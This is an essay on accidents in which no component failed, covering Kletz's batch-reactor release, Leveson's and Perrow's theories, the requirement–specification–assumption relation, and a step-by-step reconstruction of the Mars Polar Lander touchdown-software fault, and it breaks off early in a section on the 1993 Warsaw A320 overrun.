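# Accidents in which no component failed, from Mars Polar Lander to verified AI

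## How a system can be lost when every part works

A component interaction accident is a loss caused by interactions among the parts of a system when every part meets its specification. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has done the most to establish the term in safety engineering. It applies to spacecraft, aircraft, chemical plants and cars, and especially to anything controlled by software. A program does not crack or wear out, but it will carry out dangerous instructions exactly as written. Engineers can test a program against its specification, and they can prove mathematically that some programs and neural networks meet theirs. Neither a test nor a proof of this kind shows that the aircraft or reactor the software controls is safe.

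### The batch reactor

A small accident at a chemical plant in England shows how this happens. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, described it in the October 1981 issue of his safety newsletter, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers keeps online as *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. The plant belonged to another company and made its product in batches. A computer added catalyst to a reactor to start the reaction, then increased the flow of cooling water to a reflux condenser, which cooled the vapor boiling off the reactor back into liquid.

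The programmers had one rule for faults on the plant. The program had to leave all the controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm. The rule seems sensible, because a computer that cannot tell what has gone wrong should probably not start moving valves, and the alarm brings people who can investigate.

The computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and held the water at the low rate it had reached. The operators checked the gearbox and found that the oil level was normal and the signal false, but by then the reactor had overheated. The relief valve lifted and discharged the reactor's contents into the atmosphere.

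It is hard to find a part that failed. The program did what its programmers had intended. The water valve stayed where the computer had left it. The operators responded to an alarm about oil by checking the oil. Even the relief valve worked correctly, because it is meant to release the contents before the vessel bursts. A team had carried out a hazard study of the plant, but Kletz reported that its members did not understand how the program worked. They saw the computer as a "black box" that would do what they wanted without their having to know how.

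The oil signal is the exception. If the oil was at its normal level, the sensor, or something between it and the computer, gave a wrong reading. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) retells the accident as one with no component failures and omits that the signal was false. Saying that no component failed is too strong here, but the loss did not depend on the signal being false. Had the oil really been low, the computer would still have frozen the controls and the reactor would still have overheated. A better oil sensor would have prevented the accident that day but left the plant exposed to the next alarm that came at the wrong point in a batch.

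Kletz blamed what he called blanket instructions, whether to computers or to people, of the form "when a fault develops, do this". The right response may be different during start-up, in normal running and later in the batch, so he wanted engineers to consider each fault separately at each stage.

### Failure, reliability and safety

Here, a component is any part that has its own specification, such as a sensor, a program, a neural network, or a human role like the operator's. The specification is the written statement of what the component must do, and engineers check the component against it. A component fails when it behaves contrary to its specification. Leveson points out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a component's requirements may include behavior that is undesirable for the larger system, and that a component that behaves this way has not failed.

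Kletz's newsletter describes a microprocessor on one of ICI's own plants that did fail. It was supposed to switch off all its output signals if the power went out for more than 20 seconds, but when the power did go out, it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps. This counts as a failure because the microprocessor did not do what its designers had specified. The computer at the batch reactor did far more harm without failing in this sense.

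The definition also depends on the conditions the designers assumed. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would call it a brake failure, because the designers never intended the brakes to stop a car in that distance.

Verification checks that a component meets its specification. Engineers mostly do this by testing, which covers only the cases someone thought to try. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program or model satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the statement covers. Validation checks whether the specification is right for the system's purpose. The reactor program would have passed either kind of verification. Engineers could have correctly proved that, for every possible fault signal and combination of valve settings, the program would hold those settings and sound the alarm.

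Validation is harder to do from a desk. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research on how engineers work out what a system must do, found that validation depends heavily on knowledge of the setting, including its constraints and risks. At the reactor, somebody had to know both that the need for cooling grows soon after the catalyst goes in and that the program would hold the water flow constant after any alarm, because the two were dangerous only in combination. Kletz proposed that the design team ask exactly what the computer will do for every deviation, such as more flow, less flow, a higher temperature or the loss of an input signal, and what the consequences will be. If they were hazardous, the team would ask what other instructions the computer could have and what independent back-up the plant needs. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic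 Process Analysis (STPA), organizes similar questions into a fixed procedure.

More reliable parts would not prevent these accidents, although engineers have often treated them as a reliability problem. Reliability is the probability that something behaves as specified over time and under given conditions. Safety, in Leveson's definition, is the absence of accidents, which are events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A system can have either one without the other. A chemical plant may make its product very reliably for years while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area. An operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable by definition, yet operators have prevented many accidents by doing so, because the procedure was dangerous in the circumstances. Leveson blames the opposite behavior for the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear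 power plant, where operators followed the instructions from their training.

Making a component more reliable can make a system less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage is worse.

It follows that engineers can assess the reliability of a part by itself but not its safety. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* gives the example of a valve. An engineer can estimate how likely the valve is to open when it should, but can't judge whether it is safe without knowing the plant around it, because a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. Leveson applies this to software and calls it misguided to assign safety levels to software components in isolation from a particular use, as some international standards did when she wrote. The reactor program supports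 her view. In a plant where the need for cooling never changed, the same program might have run for decades without trouble.

### Perrow's system accidents and Leveson's two categories

The idea that interactions can cause accidents is older than Leveson's term for it. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the Three Mile Island accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that the usual engineering approach to safety, adding more warnings and safeguards, fails because the complexity of some systems makes failures inevitable. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the character of the system, however rare they are.

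Interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to such accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes interactive complexity as the potential for components to interact in unplanned and unexpected ways that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly changes the others, with little slack in which to step in. Perrow contrasted a dam with a chemical plant. In a dam, "a component simply failed", and the failure is easy to understand even if nobody can correct it. A chemical plant may reuse waste heat from one part of the process in an earlier or later part, so a disturbance can travel along a route that has little to do with the order of production.

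Perrow expected systems with both properties to have what he called system accidents, in which several small failures, each manageable and with some back-up, combine in a way nobody foresaw.

Sources differ on whether Perrow's term "system accident" covers accidents in which nothing failed. Leveson's 2004 paper credits him with the term for accidents that arise from interactions among components rather than from the failure of individual components. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay that applies his ideas to aviation, interprets the term in much the same way, but adds that the interface between two parts could itself count as a part, which hints at an objection to the category. Dulac and his co-authors, including Leveson, are more careful. They note that Perrow concentrated on accidents that result from failures, and they present accidents among working components as something their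 own approach adds. Their reading seems better, since Perrow's examples are about interacting failures.

Leveson distinguishes two kinds of accident. A component failure accident results from the failure of one or more components, including failures that set off others. A component interaction accident arises from interactions among components, which may be mechanical, digital, human or social, and can happen when none of them has failed. She adds that engineers usually treat component failures as random events, so they can estimate how often a pump will break and install a second one. Design errors are not random, so if the batch reactor had used two computers, each checking the other, both would have followed the same rule and kept the cooling water flow low.

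Redundancy can also introduce errors. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that flew with two versions of its computer-based control system. All the software problems found in flight testing came from the part that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

She also claims that most software-related accidents arise from interactions between components, and that such accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex. She generalized from accidents she had analyzed, and these claims are less certain than the existence of such accidents.

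The false oil signal makes the reactor hard to classify under her division. The accident looks rather like a very small version of what Perrow described, in which a trivial fault, harmless alone, met a process that happened to be at a delicate stage. But the fault contributed very little to the accident. The wrong reading about gearbox oil led to a cloud of chemicals because of the rule, which was working correctly.

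Perrow and Leveson disagree mainly over what to do. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this type if an accident would have extremely serious consequences. Dulac and his co-authors call this too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which does add complexity. Designers can also remove a hazard altogether, add interlocks, or loosen the coupling. In their example, air traffic control, controllers divide the airspace into sectors with limited handoffs between them and keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake. The reactor accident seems to support their argument. If the computer had turned up the cooling water before it added the catalyst, the freeze would probably have done no harm, and the plant would have been no more complicated.

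### What a specification has to add up to

Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, and Pamela Zave, an American computer scientist, precisely defined the gap between a correct part and a safe system. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood more basic matters, such as what it means to refine a requirement. Their work led to a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which separates the machine from the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, drawing on the paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project, and the machine as the computer-based machine that the project will build and connect to it. Requirements concern only the environment, which Zave calls "the only thing" that matters to a requirement.

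Three kinds of statement follow from the division. A system requirement, R, describes what must be true in the world, such as "the reactor does not overheat". A specification, S, describes what the machine does at the boundary where it meets the world, in terms of the signals it receives and sends. A domain assumption, D, is a belief about the environment that links the two. The condition for a good specification is then:

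**S, D ⊢ R**

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows logically from the statements on the left. If the machine does what S describes and the world is as D describes, then R must hold. The letter for the domain assumptions varies from text to text. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation to software students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

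Verifying a program P on a computer C establishes C, P ⊢ S, which means that, given how the computer works, the program meets its specification S. Combined with D, S ⊢ R, where D describes the program's environment and R is the requirement, this links the program to the requirement. But verification proves only the first formula, which doesn't contain D or R, so further work on the program cannot show that D is true or that somebody chose the right R.

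Let w(t) be the flow of cooling water to the reactor at time t, and let n(t) be the flow needed at that time to keep the reaction from overheating. Suppose a fault signal arrives at time t₀.

- R: from t₀ onward, w(t) ≥ n(t).
- S: from t₀ until an operator intervenes, w(t) = w(t₀).
- D: from t₀ until an operator intervenes, n(t) ≤ w(t₀), and after that the operator keeps the flow high enough.

R does follow from S and D. While the controls are frozen, the flow is w(t₀), which by D is at least n(t), and afterwards the operator controls the cooling. D holds in the steady middle of a batch, when the need for cooling is roughly constant and the flow has caught up with it, but just after the catalyst goes in, n(t) climbs while w(t₀) is still small, so D is false. This argument is a reconstruction, and Kletz does not report that anyone at the plant wrote down assumption D. People rarely write such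 assumptions down, which is a large part of the trouble.

So the argument can fail because D is false. Checking the logic won't reveal this, because an argument from a false assumption can still be valid. D can also include assumptions about people. Kletz describes a plant where a power failure made the computer print a long list of alarms. The designers had assumed that the operator would immediately press a button to shut down the plant. Instead, he watched the computer print and wondered what to do. Kletz thought the operator was not to blame, since a person with too much information may well do nothing.

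The entailment can also fail because S is too weak. The assumptions are then true, but the machine's specified behavior is not enough to secure the requirement. You could also describe the reactor this way. If we correct D to include the steep rise in the need for cooling after the catalyst goes in, the "hold everything" rule no longer guarantees R. A stronger S would treat an alarm during that period differently, perhaps by letting the cooling water finish its rise. Whether to call the original flaw a false assumption or a weak specification depends on which of the two you hold fixed. I doubt the choice matters much, except that it suggests different repairs, either changing the plant so that D becomes true or changing the program.

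A specification may also be too weak because it leaves something out. Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, lists three ways for "correct" software to be unsafe. The software may correctly implement requirements that specify behavior unsafe for the system. The requirements may omit some behavior needed for safety. Or the software may do something unintended beyond what the requirements describe. The third is easy to overlook because a program can satisfy every line of S and still do things that S neither requires nor forbids, and verification against S will not flag them.

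Finally, R may be missing, so there is nothing to derive and the check never takes place. *Engineering a Safer World* gives two requirements for the automatic doors of a train. The doors must not open unless the train has stopped and is properly aligned with a platform, and they must open anywhere if passengers need to get out in an emergency. A team that writes down only the platform requirement can specify a door controller, prove that the program meets the specification, and derive the requirement from true assumptions about the train. The argument will be complete and correct, but passengers will be unable to get out if the train catches fire in a tunnel.

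## Mars Polar Lander, 1999: how the landing software shut off the engines too early

NASA launched Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 to land near the south pole of Mars and study the planet's climate history for 90 days. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and wrote its software. The lander reached Mars on 3 December, apparently working normally. It turned to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and the signal stopped as planned. Controllers expected a signal from the surface a little over half an hour later, but they received none, then or in the weeks they spent trying to make contact.

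In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board concluded that the software had probably shut off the descent engines while the lander was still 40 meters above the ground. The board published a flow diagram of the program and the requirements behind it, so readers can trace the error by hand. The program failed to reset one variable to FALSE, and the document the programmers worked from lacked the sentence that might have led them to reset it.

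### The last minute of the descent

The lander came through the upper atmosphere behind a heat shield, slowed down on a parachute, and had twelve small engines for the final descent. Its three folded legs swung out into the landing position about 1,500 meters up, while it was still hanging from the parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor, called a Hall effect sensor, next to a small magnet. When the ground pushed on the foot, the magnet and sensor would move relative to each other, the magnetic field at the sensor would weaken, and the sensor would signal touchdown.

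The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because thrust after landing could tip the lander over. A tilted lander would touch down on one foot first, so the software stopped the engines on a signal from any one of the three legs.

Swinging the legs out could also set off the sensors. In tests, the jolt usually produced a touchdown signal lasting a few thousandths or hundredths of a second. In the board's reconstruction, the legs finished deploying 4 minutes and 13 seconds after the lander entered the atmosphere, and the software stored a false signal of this kind as a real touchdown. At about 5 minutes and 16 seconds, the radar measured a height of 40 meters, and the software switched on the logic that could stop the engines. Because the false touchdown was still stored, the engines stopped almost at once.

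The lander was then descending at about 13 meters per second and would have fallen the remaining 40 meters in a little over two seconds. The board gives the impact speed as 20 meters per second in one place and 22 in another. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 meters per second squared, so the impact speed would have been √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 21.6 meters per second, which fits the higher figure better. The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 meters per second.

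### The touchdown monitor, step by step

The Touchdown Monitor was the part of the flight software that checked whether the lander had reached the ground. It had three routines, shown here in slightly simplified form. The names come from the board's diagram, except that Last and Current are short for LastTouchdownIndicator and CurrentTouchdownIndicator.

```
START   (once, about 12 minutes before the 40-meter point)
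    IndicatorHealth  = GOOD
    IndicatorState   = FALSE
    EventEnabled     = DISABLED
    TouchdownMonitor = STARTED

EXECUTE   (100 times a second, for each leg)
    if TouchdownMonitor = STARTED:
        Last    = Current
        Current = new reading from the leg's sensor
        if Last = TRUE and Current = TRUE:
            IndicatorState = TRUE
        if IndicatorState = TRUE and IndicatorHealth = GOOD
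                                 and EventEnabled = ENABLED:
            shut off the engines

ENABLE   (once, at 40 meters)
    if Last = TRUE and Current = TRUE:
        IndicatorHealth = FAILED
    EventEnabled = ENABLED
```

Every 10 milliseconds, EXECUTE moves the previous sensor reading into Last and stores a new one in Current. A reading of TRUE signals touchdown. Two TRUE readings in a row set IndicatorState to TRUE, but a single one has no effect, which protects the lander against a stray reading. The engines stop when IndicatorState is TRUE, the sensor counts as healthy, and the lander has descended past 40 meters.

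Nothing in EXECUTE ever sets IndicatorState back to FALSE. After two TRUE readings in a row it stays TRUE, whatever the sensor reads afterwards.

After the loss, engineers twice deployed all three legs of a similar lander, which NASA was preparing for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at temperatures like those on Mars. In the first test, one leg gave a false signal lasting 26.5 milliseconds. Suppose that the signal starts 4 milliseconds after one reading, so that it is on from 4 to 30.5 milliseconds:

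| Time | Sensor | Last | Current | IndicatorState |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | off | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE |
| 10 ms | on | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |
| 20 ms | on | TRUE | TRUE | **TRUE** |
| 30 ms | on | TRUE | TRUE | **TRUE** |
| 40 ms | off | TRUE | FALSE | **TRUE** |
| 50 ms | off | FALSE | FALSE | **TRUE** |
| about a minute later, at 40 meters | off | FALSE | FALSE | **TRUE** |

By 50 milliseconds both readings are back to FALSE, and the sensor is working properly. EXECUTE then runs about 6,000 more times without changing anything. At 40 meters, ENABLE runs its health check. Last and Current are both FALSE, so the sensor keeps its GOOD rating and EventEnabled becomes ENABLED. The next time EXECUTE runs, all three conditions hold and the engines stop.

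The health check protected the lander against a sensor that was stuck on. Such a sensor would still read TRUE at 40 meters, so ENABLE would mark it FAILED and the program would ignore it for the rest of the landing. A brief false signal was more dangerous than a lasting one, because a sensor that had recovered passed the check and the program then accepted its stored touchdown signal.

Another leg in the same test gave a signal of 7.3 milliseconds. Readings come 10 milliseconds apart, so a signal this short can appear in at most one reading. If it does appear, Last is FALSE and Current is TRUE at that reading, and at the next one Last is TRUE and Current is FALSE. Because the two are never TRUE together, IndicatorState stays FALSE and this leg's signal would not shut off the engines early.

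A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers at least two readings. A signal between 10 and 20 milliseconds long covers either one or two, depending on when it starts. A 12-millisecond signal covers two only if it begins in the last 2 milliseconds before a reading. If every starting moment is equally likely, it has a one-in-five chance of setting IndicatorState, and a 16-millisecond signal has a three-in-five chance. The second test on the 2001 lander produced signals of 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds. The engineers concluded that the 16- and 25-millisecond signals would each have caused a premature shutdown and the 12-millisecond signal would not.

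The engineers on the 2001 project corrected the program with one line:

```
        Current = new reading from the leg's sensor
        IndicatorState = FALSE                        <- new
        if Last = TRUE and Current = TRUE:
            IndicatorState = TRUE
```

Now the program works out IndicatorState afresh at every reading, and a false signal is forgotten within 20 milliseconds of ending.

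### How sure the board could be

No data from the descent exists because the project had decided that the lander would not transmit during entry, descent and landing. Its rule was to spend resources only on things that directly helped the lander reach the surface safely. JPL's board called the decision "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one", because the designers of later landers could learn nothing from a silent loss. Nobody found the lander in pictures from orbit. Even in the sharpest, it would have been only one or two pixels across.

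The board considered 33 possible explanations and classed seven as plausible, meaning that it could not rule them out based on the design, the testing or the available data. Besides the early engine shutdown, they included ground too steep or rough to land on, propellant shifting between the tanks and unbalancing the lander, and the parachute or its attached shell coming down on top of the lander. In simulations, the lander and the parachute system came down close enough for this about 1 percent of the time.

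The engine shutdown stood out because engineers could examine the program's logic and reproduce the false leg signals in tests. Most test deployments, with Mars Polar Lander's own legs before launch and with an engineering copy, produced signals long enough to trigger the shutdown. The engineering copy may have been worn from many deployments, whereas the deployment above Mars was only the third for the flight legs, so engineers repeated the test on the less-used 2001 lander. They ran it twice, and each time at least one leg gave a signal longer than 20 milliseconds. The board judged it almost certain that at least one of the three legs had produced a false touchdown signal that the software accepted.

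The software could have shut off the engines too early only if the lander was still working when it began descending on them. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), written by a team the agency appointed to look at its Mars program, concludes that nobody can know without data whether the lander got that far. If it did, the report says, a premature shutdown is almost certain.

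Another reason for caution is that two small probes that traveled to Mars with the lander also went silent. They had separated from the spacecraft that carried them before it entered the atmosphere, so the engine shutdown can't explain their silence. Either the probes failed separately from the lander on the same day, or something affected all three. The independent team thought the probes had been too poorly tested to launch, so a separate failure would not be much of a coincidence.

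### The sentence that went missing

The engineers wrote down what the touchdown software had to do at two levels. A system-level document gave three requirements for sensing touchdown. The Software Requirements Specification then restated them for the people who would write and test the program. JPL's board printed both, and they line up roughly like this:

| System requirements | Software requirements |
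|---|---|
| 1. Sample the sensors at 100 Hz, starting before entry so that the load on the processor stays constant. | (a) Check each of the three sensors at 100 Hz during entry, descent and landing. (b) Be able to check for touchdown whether or not the software may yet generate a touchdown event. |
| 1, continued. Use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". | *Nothing* |
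| 2. Test each sensor automatically before using its data, with two readings in a row, and leave any sensor that appears failed out of the decision to stop the engines. | (c) On enabling touchdown detection, mark a sensor as bad if it reads touchdown twice in a row. |
| 3. Determine touchdown from two readings in a row from a single sensor. | (d) Generate the landing event from two touchdown readings in a row from any good sensor. |

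The project later raised the height from 12 meters to 40. The software document never included the sentence. The board thought its absence may have led the designers to let IndicatorState become TRUE high above the ground and to see no need to reset it later.

The program met requirements (a) to (d). It sampled at the right rate, checked for touchdown before and after the 40-meter point, and marked stuck sensors as bad. It generated the landing event after two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor. Requirement (d) does not specify when the two readings must occur, and the program could use readings that were a minute old.

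The gap is easy to see if we write the requirement as a property of the program. Let rᵢ(k) be the reading from leg i at the k-th run of EXECUTE, and let g be the run at which the 40-meter gate opens. The original program satisfies this:

- If the engines stop at run k, then k ≥ g, and for some good leg i and some **j ≤ k**, rᵢ(j−1) = rᵢ(j) = TRUE.

It violates this:

- If the engines stop at run k, then k ≥ g, and for some good leg i, rᵢ(**k**−1) = rᵢ(**k**) = TRUE.

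The original program satisfies a weak property that allows the two touchdown readings to come from any time since the monitor started. It violates a stronger property that requires them to be the latest two readings. The corrected program satisfies both. Someone could have correctly given a formal proof that the original code satisfies the weaker property. That property is also a fair reading of requirement (d), so someone working from the software document would not have known to prove the stronger one.

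In the formula S, D ⊢ R from the previous section, the system requirement R was that the engines stop only on the ground. The specification S guaranteed R only under the domain assumption D that a healthy leg sensor gives two touchdown readings in a row only when its foot is on the ground. Deploying the legs made D false. The corrected program still needs a weaker form of this assumption, because it would stop the engines if a healthy sensor gave a false signal across two readings in the last 40 meters. Reviewers of the lander's electronics noted that the sensor circuit had no electrical filtering and thought a very fast electrical disturbance might get through, though a single disturbance would have to last at least 10 milliseconds to cover two readings.

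The sentence missing from the software requirements might not have saved the lander. It was meant to keep false signals from stopping the engines, but it did not mention such signals. A programmer could have read it as only a ban on stopping the engines above 40 meters, which the program already obeyed. To follow it as intended, the programmer had to make the program discard all sensor data from above that height. The sentence would probably have helped more by leading to a test, because the project's engineers wrote tests to verify the stated software requirements. The board thought that a test checking that the program ignored the earlier sensor data could have caught the fault.

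One requirement that did survive helped cause the accident. The lander had to start sampling its sensors well before entry, because sudden changes in processor load had caused problems on other spacecraft. This was a sensible precaution, but with the data rule gone, the program stored the false signals in its memory. If sampling had begun at 40 meters, the false signals would already have ended.

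### Whether the software was required to ignore the false signal

Accounts of the loss differ on what the programmers had been told to do. The board wrote that the sensors' behavior at leg deployment "was understood" and that the software "was required to ignore these events", but that the requirement did not specifically describe them. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, followed the board's account closely but said only that the software "should have ignored" the false signals. She wrote that the requirements did not describe these signals, so the designers did not account for them. NASA's independent team went further and stated that there was "no software requirement to clear spurious signals" before using the sensors.

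The board is right that the system-level document contained a rule against using sensor data above 40 meters, which the board says was meant to guard against failed sensors and possible false signals. Leveson and the independent team are also right that the software document contained no such rule. The programmers worked from the software document, and the testers checked the software against it.

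"Was understood" also needs a qualification, because it was true of only some people on the project. The people who tested the legs had seen the false signals, but the board reported later in the same chapter that the software designers and the systems engineers did not know about them.

Whether the program failed depends on which document counts as its specification. The board wrote of "software errors" and held that the software had not behaved as intended. But the program did meet its own specification, the Software Requirements Specification, and by that standard it did not fail. This agrees with Leveson, who wrote that in most of the five spacecraft accidents she compared, the hardware and software components operated according to their specifications. If the system-level rule had applied directly to the programmers, the program would have failed, at least if the rule is read as intended.

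No one reported that a sensor on the lander had broken. The sensors tended to give false signals at deployment, which the independent team said is not unusual for sensors attached to moving mechanisms. The reviewers of the electronics expected the lander's sensors to work as designed, apart from some loss of margin against electrical noise.

Leveson blamed the way engineers write specifications. She observed that the extract the board printed seemed to avoid any mention of what the software should *not* do, and that industry standards often forbid requirements in that form. She acknowledged that the extract might be misleading. All four software requirements in the columns above are positive, which supports her observation, but the system requirements included two prohibitions, one against using the sensor data early and one against counting a failed sensor. The project turned the prohibition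 on failed sensors into a positive phrase about "good" ones and dropped the other. Leveson also complained that the requirements apparently came without their reasons. A programmer who had been told that the legs may give false signals when they open would have needed little further instruction.

### Chances to find the error

On 16 June 1997, two and a half years before the landing, engineers deployed the legs in a component test, and the Hall effect sensors gave false touchdown signals. Nobody recognized that the signals mattered. On 30 June, the software team held a walkthrough of the touchdown code, a group review to find mistakes. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. The board thought he would probably have known about the false signals and could have told the programmers.

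The software team could have learned of the test results in other ways, and the board could only guess why it had not. The mechanical designers may have been slow to pass the results on. A systems engineer who heard of them may have assumed that the 40-meter rule had dealt with the problem, since the signals would have ended long before the lander reached that height. The software team may never have explained to the mechanical designers how the program used the sensors, in which case the designers had no reason to think a 20-millisecond signal was worth reporting.

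Even a well-attended walkthrough was a weak check on this kind of error. The team read the code without diagrams of its logic. In their walkthroughs, they also missed a flaw in another routine, which was meant to switch the lander to its backup receiver after a long silence from Earth. After landing, the routine did nothing until the lander had received a command. If the main receiver had failed during the descent, no command could have arrived, and the lander would never have switched to the backup.

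The project ran a test that could have shown the fault directly. On 4 June 1998 engineers deployed the legs on the assembled spacecraft with the touchdown code running. The legs probably produced their usual false signals, but the sensors were miswired because of an error in a wiring drawing, so no signal reached the software. The engineers discovered this when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing and the software did not react. After the wiring was corrected, the technicians pushed on the footpads again and the sensors registered a touchdown. This confirmed the repair, but the engineers did not repeat the leg deployment.

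Another test added to the engineers' confidence. They simulated a sensor that was permanently on. The software marked it as bad, ignored it, and stopped the engines when the sensors on the other legs signaled a real touchdown. The health check could handle this fault, but the engineers did not test a sensor that came on briefly and went off again.

After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, a companion spacecraft, in September 1999, JPL set up a team of more than 50 senior engineers to look for anything that could threaten the lander. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. The tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The team had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software. The team's final report is dated 1 December 1999, two days before the landing.

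Leveson criticized the board for recommending fault trees and similar methods after the accident, because they are not very effective against design errors. The lander's history partly supports her criticism. The fault tree identified the right event, but the team then relied on a description of the software's intended behavior, which did not match how it actually behaved.

An engineer's mistake eventually exposed the fault. During a test run on the 2001 lander, he pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early in the sequence. He realized this and let go, and was surprised when the engines still shut down prematurely. Pressing and releasing the button had roughly the same effect as the legs deploying. The analysis that followed found the variable that never went back to FALSE.

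The board connected many of these lapses to money and time. JPL had asked for a lander at about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which had reached Mars in 1997. Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few people worked 80. Many key technical areas had only one person each. The board believed these conditions broke down communication between groups and left too little time to think about the unintended consequences of everyday decisions. Leveson also considered poor communication a significant factor in the loss, because the sensor test results did not reach everyone who needed them.

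### A test that found the fault afterwards

Mark Blackburn and his colleagues at the Software Productivity Consortium, an American research organization, later asked whether better testing would have caught the error. *Mars Polar Lander fault identification using model-based testing* (Blackburn, Busser and colleagues, 2001) describes their experiment, and *Interface-Driven Model-Based Test Automation* (Blackburn, Busser and Nauman, 2002) gives a more practical account.

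In model-based testing, an engineer writes the requirements as a precise model, and a tool generates tests from it. Each test pairs inputs with the output the model predicts. A second tool turns the tests into small programs that feed the inputs to the real software and compare its output with the prediction. The engineer has to describe the required behavior correctly but doesn't have to think of each test case.

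Blackburn's team modeled the touchdown requirements, including (c) and (d), from their English wording and deliberately did not look at the code first. The inputs were the readings from the three leg sensors, a signal that the monitor had started, and the command that enabled touchdown detection at 40 meters. The model treated the descent before and after the 40-meter point as separate stages, because the same sensor reading means something different in each. The team wrote the model as seven linked tables. One table defined a variable that recorded which leg had first sent false signals (1, 2 or 3, or 0 if none had). To limit the number of tests, they assumed that only one leg would send false signals at a time. They ran the resulting tests on the actual Touchdown Monitor code and, by their account, found the error in less than 24 hours.

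The result is good evidence that ordinary testing could have found the fault, as long as the tests included false signals during the early stage. It is weaker evidence that this method would have found the fault in 1998. The team reported working without knowledge of the actual cause, but they chose to model the Touchdown Monitor out of all the software on the lander, and premature shutdown was already the leading explanation by the time they published. They also knew from the start that a leg might signal touchdown as it locked into place, which the original programmers did not know. Blackburn and Busser had also invented the test generator, so they had an interest in its success.

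Blackburn and colleagues describe the fault slightly differently from the board. They wrote that after two false readings the program stopped sampling that leg and kept both readings. In the board's diagram, the program keeps sampling and the value left over is IndicatorState. The board's version is probably better, since it came from Lockheed Martin's presentations. In both versions, an old touchdown indication stays in memory until the 40-meter point.

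A bigger difference is that Blackburn and colleagues took the requirements to mean that any leg giving two false readings in the early stage should count as bad from then on. Under the 2001 correction, a leg that recovers counts as good again. Either rule would have prevented the early shutdown, and if only one leg misbehaves, the lander can still detect the ground with the other two. But in the second chamber test on the 2001 lander, two of the three legs gave signals that the software would have accepted. Had the third done the same, a program following Blackburn's rule would have ignored every sensor, and the engines would have kept firing after touchdown. The model allowed only one bad leg, so none of the generated tests could have shown this.

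## Lufthansa Flight 2904, 1993: braking systems that did not detect the landing

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft was an Airbus A320, whose computers allow the main braking devices to operate only when sensors on the landing gear indicate that it is on the ground. At Warsaw the sensors did not indicate this until nine seconds after the aircraft first touched the runway, by which time it had travelled about 750 meters. Mars Polar Lander probably had the opposite problem, with its software registering a landing too early.

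The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) reconstructs the landing second by second from the flight recorders. Both pilots were captains. The one at the controls was returning after 90 days without flying and was on the last stage of a check. The other, an instructor, was in command.

### How the A320 detected that it was on the ground

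Airliners slow down on the runway with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise after landing and destroy the lift, which puts the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Thrust reversers direct part of the engines' thrust forward.

The first two are dangerous in the air. *Reliability requirements*, a section of Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, describes reverse thrust in flight as catastrophic, and raised ground spoilers would take away the lift that holds the aircraft up. The A320 therefore had an interlock, which blocked the pilots' command until the sensors indicated a landing. The conditions differed from device to device:

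| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, **or** wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes (normal mode) | Wheel speed on both gears above 80 percent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

A shock absorber counted as compressed when it carried at least 6,300 kilograms. The pilots could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency. They could bypass the restriction on the wheel brakes by switching off the anti-skid system, but on a wet runway that would have made the wheels more likely to lock.

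The commission's report is inconsistent about the wheel brakes. Its description of the system gives the condition above, but according to its account of the landing, the brakes required a wheel speed of 72 knots. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University who put the report online, also found ambiguities and gaps in the pilots' manual when he rewrote its description of the braking systems as formal diagrams.

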